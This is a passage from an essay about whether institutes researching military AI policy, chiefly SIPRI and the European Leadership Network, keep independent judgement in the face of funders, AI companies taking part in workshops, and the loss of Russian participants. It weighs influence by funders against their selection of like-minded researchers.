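The ban came too late to affect the network's 2023 study, which used a Russian bibliography and had Russian participants. Repeating that study would now be dangerous for anyone living in Russia. Losing Russian participants could affect findings even if every researcher remained impartial. At SIPRI's early workshops, for example, a Russian expert challenged the fear of false alarms from AI. Without Russian experts present, Western specialists are less likely to challenge each other's assumptions about Russia.

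### Would the institutes pass SIPRI's own test?

In November 2026 SIPRI published the report *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun drew on it in their SIPRI essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains undue influence over the rules meant to govern it.

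Blanchard and Bruun's essay is about governments. Diplomats want companies' help because private firms build much of the technology, and the final document of the 2026 REAIM summit includes a call for states to strengthen their links with industry. States have also insisted that they alone should make the decisions. Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control of a decision does not guarantee independent judgement, and that officials also need "informed authority", which includes the ability to set the terms on which companies take part.

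Suppose a diplomat has the only vote on a safety standard but relies on a company's engineer to explain which standards are possible. The engineer says a strict test would take years to develop. If the diplomat cannot check this, the company has in effect influenced the vote.

SIPRI's researchers control what they publish, just as the diplomat controls the vote, but to be independent they must also know enough to question the people who pay or advise them. Their training prepares them better to question governments about nuclear weapons than AI companies about software. Companies may therefore pose a greater risk to the institutes' judgement on AI than the governments that fund them.

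The institutes already work with such companies. In February 2025 SIPRI held a workshop on bias in military AI and the laws of war. Attendees included governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross, OpenAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Companies could gain from a definition of bias under which their products already counted as unbiased. But the Red Cross had no such interest and knows the laws of war well, so its presence was a useful safeguard. SIPRI's review does not describe what the companies argued.

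SIPRI's 2016 policy would not help much here because it covers funders, and a company can influence a workshop without giving the institute money. SIPRI could deal with this by inviting technical experts with no stake in the products and publishing who attended, although some participants speak more freely if they aren't named.

Private companies also took part in one of the European Leadership Network's workshops in 2023. Saltini praised their technical knowledge and wanted them to inform talks between governments, but did not discuss their commercial interests. But there is little sign that companies steered the findings in their own favor, since the moratorium would have kept their most advanced models out of important military uses.

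### Influence or selection?

An institute's conclusions may suit its funder even if the funder changed no one's mind. Suppose ten specialists study AI in nuclear command. Five conclude that only abolishing nuclear weapons would make it safe, and five that better safeguards would be enough. If a government funds only the second group, every new report will recommend safeguards, although no researcher has hidden or altered a view.

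Egeland and Pelopidas worried about this effect on the whole field. SIPRI's rules may even encourage it, since they require the institute and its donor to share a vision of what the money is for. The requirement protects researchers from having to work towards a goal they reject, but it also makes a donor and an institute with very different goals unlikely to work together.

The funders' choice of institutes that were already interested in the subject explains several of the cases better than pressure does. SIPRI was interested in responsible AI research before the EU paid for its programme. Boulanin had published on cyber threats and nuclear dangers before Carnegie's competition, and the European Leadership Network had studied the P5 with a foundation's money before the State Department supported its work on AI.

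Stronger rules against interference would help if funders were pressing researchers to change their reports, but they would not address selection. That would require either a wider range of funders or grants that let researchers choose their own questions. Sweden's core grant to SIPRI could serve that purpose, even though it comes from a government.

Some documents could help to distinguish influence from selection. Comparing the original grant proposals with the final agreements would show whether funders had changed the questions, and drafts with funders' comments would show any pressure on the conclusions. The minutes of SIPRI's committee might reveal which donors it had refused. Self-censorship would not appear in these documents, because researchers would have left the material out before funders saw a draft. Detecting it would require confidential interviews with the researchers who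 worked on these AI studies, and nobody appears to have published any.
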